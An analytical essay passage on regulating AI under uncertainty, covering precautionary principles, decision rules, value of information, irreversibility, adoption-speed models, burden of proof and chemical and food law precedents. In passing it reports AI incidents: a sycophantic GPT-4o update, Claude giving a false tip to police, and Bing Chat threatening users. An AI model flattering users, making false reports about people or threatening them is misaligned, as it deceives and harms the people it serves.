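*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that cost-benefit analysis can itself support precaution when AI systems are closely connected to other systems. For example, a failure in an AI system that helps run critical infrastructure could spread quickly to other safety-critical systems. An estimate that covered only the first system would leave out most of the damage. This argument is stronger for software that runs a power grid than for a chatbot whose answers a pharmacist checks.

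### Weak and strong forms of the precautionary principle

Maximin is one precise version of the precautionary principle, but governments and campaigners use the term "precautionary principle" for several different ideas. In its weak form, the principle is that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protective measures. Sunstein quotes the Rio Declaration of 1992, which applies this idea to "threats of serious or irreversible damage" and to measures that are cost-effective. He considers the weak form a truism, but a useful one when companies demand proof of harm before accepting any rule.

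The strong form makes possible harm a reason to restrict an activity, even if the evidence is speculative and the restriction is expensive. Some versions prohibit the activity until its supporters show that it is safe. (Who has to show what is a separate question, about the burden of proof.)

The weak form allows the regulator to refuse the chatbot or limit its release without first proving that it is dangerous, but doesn't specify which to do. The strong form appears to require refusal, since either kind of release could hurt someone.

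Sunstein's best-known criticism of the strong precautionary principle is that it is paralysing. The principle forbids every step that might cause serious harm, and refusing to approve an AI system might cause serious harm too, so it forbids refusal. He says that in practice people avoid this paralysis by looking at only some of the dangers.

This criticism does not apply to maximin in the same way. A regulator following maximin chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, so the rule gives an answer unless the worst outcomes are equally bad. Someone could argue that they are, because advanced AI may cause human extinction, but without it we may fail to prevent extinction from some other cause. If both scenarios are realistic, maximin gives no reason to choose between allowing advanced AI and preventing it.

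The precautionary principle also has intermediate forms. Sunstein describes four versions distinguished by the legal scholar Richard Stewart. One is the weak form, and the others require a margin of safety, the best available protective technology, or a ban. Staged release with careful monitoring would probably fit the version that requires the best available technology, so a regulator could call it precautionary without adopting maximin.

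*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the precautionary principle has spread from environmental law to public health and dangerous technologies. It also argues that the unsettled scientific debate over whether AI poses an existential threat could in theory make precautionary regulation necessary. Even if so, officials would still have to decide which of these versions of the principle to apply.

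### Farber's middle way

The legal scholar Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, proposes a version that also guards against losing the best case. Under the "α-precautionary principle", officials answer three questions:

- What is the best outcome plausible enough to consider?
- What is the worst one?
- How optimistic or pessimistic should we be in balancing them?

The answer to the last question is α, the weight on the worst case. If an option would cost W in the worst case and B in the best case, the regulator treats its cost as αW + (1 − α)B. This is the Hurwicz rule with α applied to the worst case instead of the best. For the chatbot, the regulator refuses if α is above 57% and releases openly if it is below 14%.

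Farber mainly considers cases where models disagree. Suppose one model estimates the expected harm of a decision at $1 billion and another at $10 billion, and nobody knows how likely either model is to be correct. With α at 0.5, and setting aside any extra aversion to risk, the regulator would act as if the expected harm were $5.5 billion.

The worst case deserves particular attention when a system has feedback. Farber compares such a system to a microphone near its own loudspeaker, where turning the volume down slightly helps a little but turning it up slightly can produce a shriek. Extreme outcomes are more likely in these systems than a bell curve would suggest, but they are still so rare that there is little data for estimating their probability. Farber proposes cutting off the range of outcomes at a plausible worst case and giving that case a heavy weight.

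Farber applied the method to climate change and nanotechnology. The worst climate outcome could be the collapse of the world economy, which Farber valued at $1,000 trillion. Suppose that the best outcome is a benefit of $1 trillion from warming, and that an optimist sets α at only 0.01. Doing nothing still counts as costing 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 1, or about $9 trillion, so a serious investment in cutting emissions is worthwhile. (Farber seems to have dropped a zero. The source puts the loss at 10¹⁶ dollars, which is $10,000 trillion and would raise the answer to about $99 trillion.)

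Nanotechnology was different because it could also bring very large benefits, such as new cancer treatments and clean water. Farber thought the method would justify safety studies and limits on public exposure until more was known, but not a halt to research. Advanced AI has a worst case as bad as that of climate change and potential benefits at least as large as those of nanotechnology, so the method gives no obvious answer. Much would depend on which extremes the officials considered plausible.

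Farber's method has the advantage of making that choice explicit. Politicians and the public can argue about the three questions without understanding the models. Farber also suggests that a central office, such as the one that reviews US regulations, publish standard values of α, which would make it harder for an agency to be optimistic about one industry and pessimistic about another.

### Who chooses the options and the worst cases?

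Every rule needs a list of options and a list of outcomes, and the people who write the lists can influence the decision.

| Rule | What the regulator must know | How someone could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Which option has the least bad worst outcome | Add or remove a worst case |
| Insufficient reason | Every possibility and the value of every outcome | Split one possibility into several |
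| Minimax regret | The value of every outcome | Add an extreme option |
| Hurwicz rule, Farber's α | The best and worst outcomes, and a weight | Exaggerate either extreme, or pick a convenient weight |
| Breakeven analysis | The value of every outcome, and on which side of the threshold the probability lies | Raise or lower a loss to move the threshold |

Maximin needs the least information, because the regulator only has to rank the worst outcomes. But one new scenario can reverse the ranking, and the company only has to show that the scenario is realistic, not that it is likely. Suppose the company persuades the regulator that patients who are denied the chatbot might turn to an unapproved one, with a loss of 35. The worst outcome of refusal is then worse than that of staged release, so the regulator switches to staged release.

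Sunstein calls the principle of insufficient reason essentially arbitrary. The probabilities it assigns depend on how the possibilities are listed, so the regulator's decision can change without any new evidence about the chatbot. If a consumer group divides "dangerous" into "gives wrong doses" and "helps people to poison others", there are three possibilities, each with a probability of one third. Staged release is then worth (40 − 30 − 30)/3, or about −7, and the regulator refuses. If the company instead lists seven ways of being safe and one of being dangerous, the probability of danger falls to 12.5% and the regulator chooses open release.

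Minimax regret has a stranger weakness, because adding an option that nobody chooses can change the choice among the others. According to the course notes *Decision rules when the agent is ignorant of all probabilities*, this makes the rule fail a test proposed by the mathematician John Milnor. Suppose the company adds a fourth option, letting the chatbot write prescriptions by itself, worth 500 if it is safe and −1,000 if it is dangerous. The largest regrets become 500 for refusal, 460 for staged release, 400 for open release and 1,000 for the new option. The regulator therefore rejects the new option and chooses open release, which may be what the company wanted.

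Opponents of the chatbot can do the same. They might propose refusing it and also recalling similar products already on sale. This option is worth −20 if such chatbots are safe and 80 if they are dangerous. If it is the only option added to the original three, the largest regrets are 100 for refusal, 110 for staged release, 480 for open release and 120 for the recall. Refusal has the smallest, so the regulator refuses the chatbot and doesn't order the recall.

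With the Hurwicz rule or Farber's method, a company can change the regulator's decision by promising a larger benefit. At equal weights on the best and worst cases, the regulator chooses staged release, which is worth 5. If the company raises the best case for open release from 100 to 500, open release becomes worth 50 and the regulator chooses it instead. The calculation leaves out every outcome between the best and worst cases, even if nearly all of the plausible outcomes lie there.

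The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz concludes from such problems that "all rules for decision-making under ignorance are terrible." He sides with the Bayesians, who would assign a probability anyway. This would avoid some of the tricks, since proposing a reckless alternative does not change the expected value of staged release. But an official who has to make up the probability can pick one that supports the decision they already favor.

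Breakeven analysis seems the best place to start, because it requires only enough precision about the probability to make the decision, and it shows everyone where the threshold is. People can manipulate the result through the payoffs, so the regulator should fix the options and outcomes before calculating, then repeat the calculation with the worst cases that each side proposes. If staged release comes out best every time, the argument about rules doesn't matter; otherwise, the regulator at least knows which assumption it has to defend.

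### Harms missing from the list

As they stand, none of these rules accounts for harms that nobody has listed. Dominitz and Manski try to include them by adding a "residual state", which covers anything the list leaves out. The regulator cannot know the payoffs in this state but may be able to put limits on them. The regulator then assigns the state a number between 0 and 1 to show how seriously to take it. This number is not a probability, and the numbers for different states need not add up to one.

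Suppose that, if a surprise occurs, refusing the chatbot would be better than staged release by anywhere from 0 to 200, and open release would be no better than staged release. If "safe" and "dangerous" each have a weight of 1 and the surprise has a weight of m, the largest weighted regret from staged release is the greater of 60 and 200m. The largest from refusal is still 100. So the regulator should choose staged release if m is below one half and refusal if m is above one half.

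On this account, precaution is reasonable when surprises are likely to be unpleasant and one option is much more exposed to them than the other. Open release to millions of people seems much more exposed than a trial in a few clinics, where a surprise would affect fewer patients. Choosing m is difficult. Dominitz and Manski admit that a decision-maker may struggle to put a number on a state defined as "none of the above", and they plan to study whether people can do so in realistic settings.

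## Should a regulator wait for more evidence?

People who want to wait for more evidence about AI can mean opposite things. A cautious official may want to keep the medicines chatbot away from patients until more tests are finished. The company may want to sell it now and have the regulator delay new rules until someone shows that it does harm.

Regulators face an evidence dilemma because they can act too early or too late. This problem is older than AI. David Collingridge observed in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easiest to change while it is new, when nobody can foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The legal scholars Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser argue in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that not acting on AI is itself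 a decision, and compare it to letting pollution continue unchecked before starting to clean it up.

A regulator usually has to decide whether one more test, or one more year, is worth the delay. *Regulating Under Uncertainty*, as Krishnamurthy reports in *Governments must act on AI risks despite uncertainty, warns report*, cautions governments against waiting for perfect and complete information. That warning is easy to agree with because hardly anyone proposes waiting that long.

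### What another test is worth

The value of information is how much a regulator can expect a given test to improve the outcome of its decision. We can calculate it for the chatbot using the earlier payoffs (100 or −400 for open release, 40 or −30 for staged release, and 0 for refusal) and an assumed 20% chance of danger. Staged release is then worth 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 30 = 26 on average, and open release is worth nothing. Without more evidence, the regulator should choose staged release.

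With a perfect test, the regulator would release the chatbot openly if it was safe, for a gain of 100, and refuse it otherwise. This policy is worth 80 on average, 54 more than staged release, so no real test can be worth more than 54 to this regulator.

Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose 20% of chatbots are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of those but also wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The test will correctly flag 16% of all chatbots (0.2 × 0.8) and wrongly flag 8% (0.8 × 0.1), so two thirds of its warnings are correct.

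| Test result | How likely | Chance of danger afterwards | Best option | Value of that option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24% | 67% | Refusal | 0 |
| Passed | 76% | 5% | Open release | 74 |

On average, a regulator who runs this test and follows the result can expect 56, which is 30 more than staged release without it.

A test adds nothing if no result would change the decision. Kaur's 520-question test is an example. If a dangerous chatbot passes it 59% of the time and a safe one 77% of the time, as in Kaur's comparison, a pass lowers the chance of danger from 20% to 16%, and at least one failure raises it to 31%. Staged release is the best option anywhere between 14% and 57%. A regulator who hears only "pass" or "fail" will therefore choose staged release either way, and the pharmacists who checked the answers have wasted their time. (Three or more failures would justify refusal,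 but that would happen in about one test in 200.)

The same test would be useful to a regulator who started at 16%, because a pass would lower the estimated chance of danger to 13% and justify open release. A test's value depends on the regulator's initial estimate as well as on the test itself. An official who asks for more evidence should be able to name a result that would change the decision, and so should a company that says the evidence against its product is too weak.

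Waiting for the result also reduces the payoff. Suppose that the developer will replace the chatbot after a year, that the payoffs build up evenly over that year, and that the regulator refuses the chatbot while the test runs. A six-month test then leaves only half of the 56, or 28, which is barely better than starting a staged release today. A seven-month test leaves 23, which is worse than starting the staged release today. Slow tests are therefore worth little for products with short lives, unless the results also apply to the next version.

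The regulator can avoid some of this loss by starting a staged release and testing at the same time. Six months of staged release are worth 13, bringing the total to 41. But this works only if the regulator can still withdraw the chatbot when the test result arrives.

### When a decision cannot be undone

A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can't recall the copies. A release can also become permanent because people come to rely on the product. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the example of schools that may be unable to stop using language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm students' learning.

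Suppose the chatbot stays in use for two years, with the same payoffs each year, and has a 10% chance of being dangerous. At the end of the first year, the regulator will learn for certain whether the chatbot is dangerous, whatever it decided at the start. The table shows the expected total payoff over both years.

| First-year decision | If the regulator can withdraw an open release | If an open release is permanent |
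|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 90 | 90 |
| Staged release | 123 | 123 |
| Open release | 140 | 100 |

Open release is the best choice if the regulator can reverse it, and staged release is best if it can't. The two figures for open release differ by 40 because a permanent release carries a 10% chance of losing 400 in the second year. Economists call the benefit of being able to change course later "option value". Open release is justified up to a 14% chance of danger if the regulator can reverse it, as before, but only up to about 7% if the release is permanent.

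Refusing to approve a system can also close options. A small company that can't sell its chatbot for a year may go bankrupt, and a rule may affect how engineers design a system long after the legislature repeals it. It is a mistake for a regulator to ignore the value of keeping options open, or to count it only as a reason for caution.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

The regulator in that example learned the truth after a year even if nobody used the chatbot. Economists have built several models of how fast society should adopt a risky technology, and the speed they recommend depends largely on whether they assume that society can learn how risky the technology is without using it.

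Acemoglu and Lensman do make it. In their model, many sectors of the economy can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw that leads to a disaster. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that switched cannot go back. Time passing without a disaster is good news, and it arrives at the same rate however many sectors have switched. If μ₀ is the initial probability that the flaw exists and λ is the yearly rate at which it would show itself, the probability after t quiet years is

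μ₀e^(−λt) / (1 − μ₀ + μ₀e^(−λt)).

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the model with a 20% chance of a flaw that would take 20 years on average to appear. After ten years without a flaw appearing, that probability falls only to 13%, and after 40 such years it is about 3%. They also assume that half of the sectors could not switch back to the old technology and that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to start with the least dangerous sectors and add others slowly. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one.

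If the technology grows 1.8 percentage points faster, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth slows adoption in the model because the damage grows with the technology's power. It also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay gives up relatively little of it. When the possible damage is small compared with a sector's output, faster growth favours faster adoption instead.

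The case for delay in this model depends on irreversibility. If every sector could switch back immediately, each should adopt the new technology as soon as it is more productive. Acemoglu and Lensman say that nobody knows the true parameter values, so the figures of 40 and 60 years are only illustrative. Faster adoption could be right if regulation prevented misuse, or if society learned to use the technology safely by adopting it early.

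Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models the last possibility over two periods. The chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of people using the technology, so there is no chance of discovering one if nobody uses it.

Suppose this applies to the chatbot, and the regulator chooses only how many people may use it. At a 20% chance of danger, open release is worth nothing on average in the first period, but it reveals whether the chatbot is dangerous. If the regulator can then withdraw it, the second period is worth 80. Refusing release in the first period would reveal nothing. If the regulator cannot withdraw the chatbot once it is released, releasing it to everyone is worth nothing over both periods, while releasing it to half of them first is worth 20. Half-scale use has a 50% chance of exposing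 a danger, and the regulator could then at least protect the other half.

Learning can even justify releasing a product that the regulator expects to do more harm than good at first. When adoption is reversible, Gans's reasoning favours full adoption if the probability of harm is at most

(1 + δ)b / (d + δb),

where b is the benefit, d is the damage and δ is the weight on the second period. (The 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but a plus sign follows from its proof.) For the chatbot, b is 100 and d is 500, since a dangerous release loses 400 overall. If both periods count equally, the limit is one third, compared with one fifth for a regulator who cannot learn.

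Gans compares this with learning in a laboratory, which needs no users. The table shows how the prospect of learning changes the best level of adoption in the first period. An optimist here is a regulator who would allow the technology even without learning, and a pessimist is one who would not.

| How society learns | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| By use | More adoption | Less for an optimist, more for a mild pessimist |
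| In the laboratory | No change | Less for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Gans argues that laboratory studies work well for products such as medicines, but less well where people change their behaviour in response to AI. A laboratory study might show that a chatbot writes good essays without showing whether students stop trying. Letting students use the chatbot may be the only way to find out, and schools could probably recover from a bad year. Releasing a model is a much worse way to find out whether it helps people build biological weapons, because the evidence might be an attack.

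In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) consider developers who are more optimistic than the public about their own products. A tax on harm would deter these developers only to the extent that they expect harm, and the regulator can't observe their expectations. Guerreiro and colleagues show that the regulator does better to either allow release or require a trial with a limited number of users, then approve or withdraw the product based on the results. They find the trial valuable when uncertainty is high and the regulator can reverse the release.

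The two kinds of learning can occur together. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both, and for a regulator who doesn't know what the firm has learned. They show that the best worst-case guarantee comes from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much the firm may scale up the technology in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and raises the cap as reassuring evidence arrives.

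Koh and Sanguanmoo explain that the firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks, so if it sees a reason to stay below the cap, the regulator would want it to go slowly too. The cap stops a firm that wants to go faster. Whatever the firm knows, the regulator does at least as well on average as it would by controlling the technology directly with its own information. They also prove that, with a finite number of technology levels, this is the only policy among those with the best guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through.

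This result also assumes irreversibility, because the firm in the model can never scale back. Going slowly is valuable because it lets the firm stop at a low level if bad news arrives. A policy with the best guarantee may also do worse on average than another policy. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the limit should be, who should set it or how to enforce it.

In 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, for at least six months. Koh and Sanguanmoo say that the pause seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. The second reason is better, because a few years without harm are weak evidence of safety. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, three such years would lower the chance of a hidden flaw only from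 20% to about 18%.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, contains a similar warning. It describes a firm that becomes slightly more optimistic after each stage that passes without a disaster. The firm is always just confident enough to continue, although a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. Under a simple tax, there is no limit to how bad the outcome can be, which is one reason Koh and Sanguanmoo prefer a hard cap.

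### The case for holding off on rules

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill setting safety requirements for the most advanced AI models, and called for risk management practices "rooted in science and fact". Several members of Congress had urged the veto in an open letter, saying there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes both as part of a diverse group that wants strong evidence before governments commit to strict rules. The group also includes the investor Martin Casado, who would keep existing rules until researchers understand how much danger AI adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems.

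The lack of observed harm was a fairly weak objection to SB 1047. The bill was mainly about future models, and the absence of harm from 2024 models didn't show that later ones would be safe. The objection is stronger against rules that are expensive or hard to reverse, because a regulator who doesn't know how a harm would arise may choose the wrong remedy.

The policy researcher Bronwyn Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that risk management assumes knowledge of outcomes that nobody has for generative AI, so it cannot prevent harms that nobody foresees. Howell argues that some harm is inevitable while society learns. She would write rules for particular uses instead of for AI in general, and rely more on insurance and on compensating people after they are harmed.

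A second model by Gans, in which liability for harm often does better than advance restrictions, gives some support for this. But liability can also discourage innovation. Gans's first paper cites a finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. And compensation is a poor remedy for a catastrophe, since the company may not be able to pay and the victims may be dead.

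The computer scientist Anthony Finkelstein makes a more practical case in *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), an essay published under the pen name "prof serious". He is president of City St George's, University of London, and was the British government's Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security, according to BusinessLDN's *Sir Anthony Finkelstein*. He accepts safety rules that have a credible technical basis but objects to those based on conjecture about what AI might do.

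He worries most that such rules restrict the experiments needed to understand the danger, so that "uncertainty justifies restrictions, and the restrictions act to preserve the uncertainty". He also worries that rules protect established companies, and that officials who have passed an ambitious law will pay less attention to undramatic problems that are already hurting people. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) likewise warn in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* that overly strong regulation reduces experimentation.

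Finkelstein proposes an observatory instead of rules for speculative harms. Its staff would have access to data on how people use AI, collect reports of incidents and near misses, and have direct contact with authorities that could quickly change or restrict a system. Those authorities could act on a near miss before anyone was hurt.

How well this would work depends on how quickly a harm becomes visible. OpenAI noticed its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, but Anthropic took 72 days to discover Claude's false tip to the police. An observatory would be less useful for harms that appear all at once or for models whose weights anyone can download.

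It would also need legal powers, because companies will not always volunteer embarrassing data. Finkelstein is therefore asking for some regulation now, and his proposal is closer to the other side's than his criticism suggests.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues reply that a shortage of evidence can be a reason to regulate. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to include a nutrition label is a process rule. They concede that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these rules produce the missing information.

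Casper and colleagues doubt that waiting alone would produce more evidence. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because an opposing lawyer might use the document in court. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure, and technology companies pay for much of the research. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns at a fixed rate, but if Casper and colleagues are right, the rate depends partly on the law.

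They propose 15 goals. A government would set up an institute to study AI risks, and developers would register their most advanced systems. They would document how they intend each system to behave, what risks they and outside assessors have found, how they plan to reduce those risks and what happens after release. Developers would also document their security, computing power and procedures for shutting a system down. Regulators would see all of this, the public would see a redacted version, and courts could compare a company's records with those of its peers. The other goals are to label AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents promptly. By their count, the European Union fully met nine of the 15 goals in February 2025 and the United Kingdom met one.

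Some companies would object to the burden of paperwork. Casper and colleagues answer that it costs much less than a ban, and that the leading developers have already promised some of the most demanding items. Others would object that the information might lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that policymakers would then have been persuaded by evidence, which is what supporters of evidence-based policy say they want.

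These replies are persuasive for inexpensive requirements such as registration and incident reporting. But information is only worth collecting if someone might act on it. An agency with too few experts to read the reports would gain little from them and might take false comfort in having them, as Finkelstein fears. Process rules also leave the product on sale while evidence accumulates. If the first clear evidence is likely to be a catastrophe, a regulator may need to restrict the product itself before the reports arrive.

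Rishi Bommasani and colleagues take a position between the two camps. Their 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (quoted by Casper and colleagues), calls for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". It also calls for a registry, incident reporting and more testing. In a 2025 *Science* article, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that evidence should inform policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence.

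Casper and colleagues criticise the 2024 article for setting milestones too vague to measure, such as a "taxonomy of risk vectors", and for giving regulators no particular role in the registry or the reporting. They also point out that five of its 17 authors had industry affiliations that it did not disclose. This complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that the article's argument is wrong. The two groups are fairly close on the central question, since both would demand more evidence for a ban than for a reporting requirement.

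### How good are the historical analogies?

Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence about AI with the campaigns that delayed action on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They place two similar-sounding quotations side by side without naming their sources. One is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and the other is from the 2024 letter against SB 1047.

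But the doctor was disputing existing findings. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas nobody in 2024 had comparable findings about catastrophes from AI. The tobacco case better supports a narrower point, that companies with something to lose should not control the evidence. S. J. Green, who headed research at British American Tobacco and helped with its campaign, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

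The regulation of chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, is a closer precedent for acting early. In 1974 chemists predicted that these gases would damage the ozone layer. The United States banned most spray cans containing them in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. Laboratory chemistry supported the prediction, manufacturers had substitutes, and the gases stay in the atmosphere for decades. Researchers understand much less about how an AI system might cause a catastrophe, and substitutes for AI systems are less obvious.

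Howell's *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, gives examples of early rules that turned out badly. One is the British Locomotives Act of 1865, which required someone to walk at least 60 yards in front of every self-propelled vehicle with a red flag, which limited the vehicle to walking pace. Howell thinks lawmakers were applying their experience of bolting horses to machines that mostly don't bolt. Parliament repealed the rule in 1896. Howell says many more people were then hurt because they were used to slow vehicles and failed to get out of the way of fast ones, but gives no figures.

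The red flag is good evidence that lawmakers can choose the wrong remedy, but weaker evidence that they should have done nothing. Cars did turn out to be dangerous, and governments later imposed speed limits and driving tests. Howell's other main example is European broadband, where regulators made companies share their networks with competitors, as they had done with telephone monopolies. Howell says this significantly deterred investment in rival networks. Regulators meant the rule to make service cheaper through competition, but Howell does not weigh that possible benefit against the loss of investment.

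A regulator can't use the examples from Casper and colleagues or from Howell to work out how often early rules succeed. Casper and colleagues chose dangers that proved real, Howell chose rules that proved clumsy, and neither counts the cases that would support the other's argument.

The examples are more informative about the consequences of a mistake. Britain kept its red-flag law for 31 years, while Vermont repealed a similar one after two. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued strict guidelines for experiments that combined DNA from different species. The accidents scientists had feared did not happen, and the agency began to relax the guidelines within three years. The original guidelines were probably stricter than necessary, but genetic engineering still became a large industry. A regulator that wants AI companies to make their product releases reversible has the same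 reason to write rules it can change quickly.

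## Who should bear the burden when the evidence is insufficient?

A regulator can test the medicines chatbot, consult experts and wait a year, and still not know whether it is safe. The outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof. The company can sell the chatbot if the regulator has to show that it is dangerous, but not if the company has to show that it is safe.

Suppose the evidence can't settle whether 40 chatbots are safe, and 30 of them are in fact safe and 10 dangerous. Requiring the companies to prove safety would keep all 40 from patients, including the 30 safe ones, while requiring the regulator to prove danger would release them all. With the earlier payoffs for open release (a gain of 100 for a safe chatbot and a loss of 400 for a dangerous one), releasing all 40 would gain 3,000 and lose 4,000, so the companies should bear the burden. If a dangerous chatbot did half as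 much harm, the loss would fall to 2,000 and the regulator should bear it.

The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence has to be. A stricter standard for companies means approving fewer dangerous systems and blocking more safe ones. For example, a regulator might receive 1,000 applications, 200 of them for dangerous chatbots, and use the same test as before, which catches 80% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. The regulator can raise the standard by requiring each chatbot to pass several such tests. The table assumes that the tests' errors are independent and counts each safe chatbot refused as a loss of 100.

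| Tests to pass | Dangerous chatbots approved | Safe chatbots refused | Total loss if each dangerous one costs 400 | Total loss if each costs 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 80 | 24,000 | 168,000 |
| 2 | 8 | 152 | 18,400 | 47,200 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 217 | 22,300 | 28,100 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 275 | 27,600 | 28,800 |

Two tests are best at the lower level of harm and three at the higher. With more tests than that, the regulator loses more by refusing safe chatbots than it gains by catching the few remaining dangerous ones. Real tests would share some blind spots, so extra ones would help less than they do here. A legislature that tells companies to "prove it is safe" without setting a standard leaves much of the decision to someone else.

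A law can also separate the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade. US regulators can make manufacturers pay for tests of a chemical already on sale, but the regulators have to show that it is dangerous enough to restrict. If the results are inconclusive, the manufacturers can keep selling it.

### Laws that deal with missing information

Outside AI, legislators have often had to write rules for products that nobody fully understood.

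| Law | Trigger | Duty | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chemicals law, new substances (TSCA section 5) | The regulator has too little information for a reasoned evaluation | The regulator must restrict or prohibit the substance | No fixed end date |
| US chemicals law, tests (TSCA section 4) | The regulator needs data for a review, or lacks data on a substance that may be dangerous or widespread | Companies must test and report | Five years after the data arrive, or later if they took longer to develop |
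| EU chemicals law (REACH) | A company wants to make or import at least a tonne a year | The company must register data first | No fixed end date, but the company must update the data |
| EU food law (Regulation 178/2002, Article 7) | An assessment finds possible harm, but scientific uncertainty remains | Authorities may impose a proportionate provisional measure | Review within a reasonable period |
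| World trade law (SPS Agreement, Article 5.7) | Scientific evidence is insufficient | A government may impose a provisional measure, and must seek the missing evidence | Review within a reasonable period |
| US drug approval | A company wants to sell a new drug | The company must first run trials that show safety and effectiveness | Approval or refusal; the regulator can later withdraw approval |

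The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, the main US law on industrial chemicals, requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. Under the current section 5, EPA can clear the chemical if it finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk. If EPA has too little information to judge, it must issue an order that limits or prohibits the chemical, without considering cost. If EPA is late, it usually has to refund the company's fee, but it still has to decide, and the company can't start production until it does.

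This trigger used to be harder to meet. When Rawson (1994) described the law, EPA needed a second finding, such as that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk. Today the lack of information is enough. EPA still has to use some judgement, because it may restrict the chemical only as far as necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk, and it lacks the information to evaluate that risk.

Section 4 allows EPA to make companies produce the missing data. Under the original route, EPA generally has to find that a chemical may be dangerous before it can require tests. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, calls this a "Catch-22" because EPA needs data to justify asking for data. EPA's *TSCA Section 4 Test Orders* describes a second route, added by Congress in 2016, which lets the agency order tests when it needs the results to review a new chemical or evaluate an existing one.

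The EU's chemicals law, REACH, requires companies to submit data before they sell a substance, under an article titled "No data, no market". They must supply more data as their production grows. However, registering a substance does not mean it has been approved, and authorities that want to restrict it generally have to justify the restriction themselves.

*Hazard and risk in EU chemicals legislation* (2026), by ChemSec, a group that campaigns against toxic chemicals, explains that authorities can presume a risk when widely used products contain some of the most harmful substances, such as chemicals that cause cancer. They don't have to calculate how much of the substance reaches people. An AI regulator could similarly presume that a model able to design a pathogen is too dangerous to publish, without estimating how many people would misuse it. This would help officials who don't know who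 will use a model, but only if they know what it can do.

Medicines face the strictest of these rules. The US Food and Drug Administration must refuse to approve a new drug if it has insufficient information to determine whether the drug is safe.

Food law starts from the opposite default, because companies can sell most foods without approval. The preamble to the EU's 2002 regulation (EUR-Lex) says that earlier uses of the precautionary principle had created barriers to trade in food, so Article 7 set common conditions for provisional measures. Britain has kept the article in its own *General Food Law*, under which the time allowed for reviewing these measures depends on the danger and the kind of evidence still missing.

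The World Trade Organization's SPS Agreement, which covers food safety and animal and plant health, bars governments from maintaining a measure "without sufficient scientific evidence" (Article 2.2). Article 5.7, quoted in full in Lang (2008), makes an exception for provisional measures. A government that uses the exception must base its measure on the relevant information available, seek more, and review the measure within a reasonable time.

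The SPS Agreement requires the government to find the missing evidence, whereas TSCA can require the company to do it. An AI regulator would struggle to find that evidence itself, because the developer controls the model and the records of how people use it. Neither the EU article nor the SPS Agreement makes a provisional measure expire automatically, so if nobody does the research, a government can review the measure, find that the uncertainty remains, and keep the measure in place.

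### How strong must the suspicion be?

A court in Luxembourg gave the leading European answer in a dispute about animal feed. In December 1998 the EU's Council of ministers banned four antibiotics that farmers used to make animals grow faster. The Council feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people, making the drugs less useful in human medicine. Pfizer sued, as the only producer of one of the four antibiotics, virginiamycin.

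The evidence was mixed. Denmark had already banned virginiamycin, but the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition found no immediate risk to public health there and said the Danish data did not justify a ban. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats with new evidence that resistance could be transferred, but the committee replied that it added nothing new.

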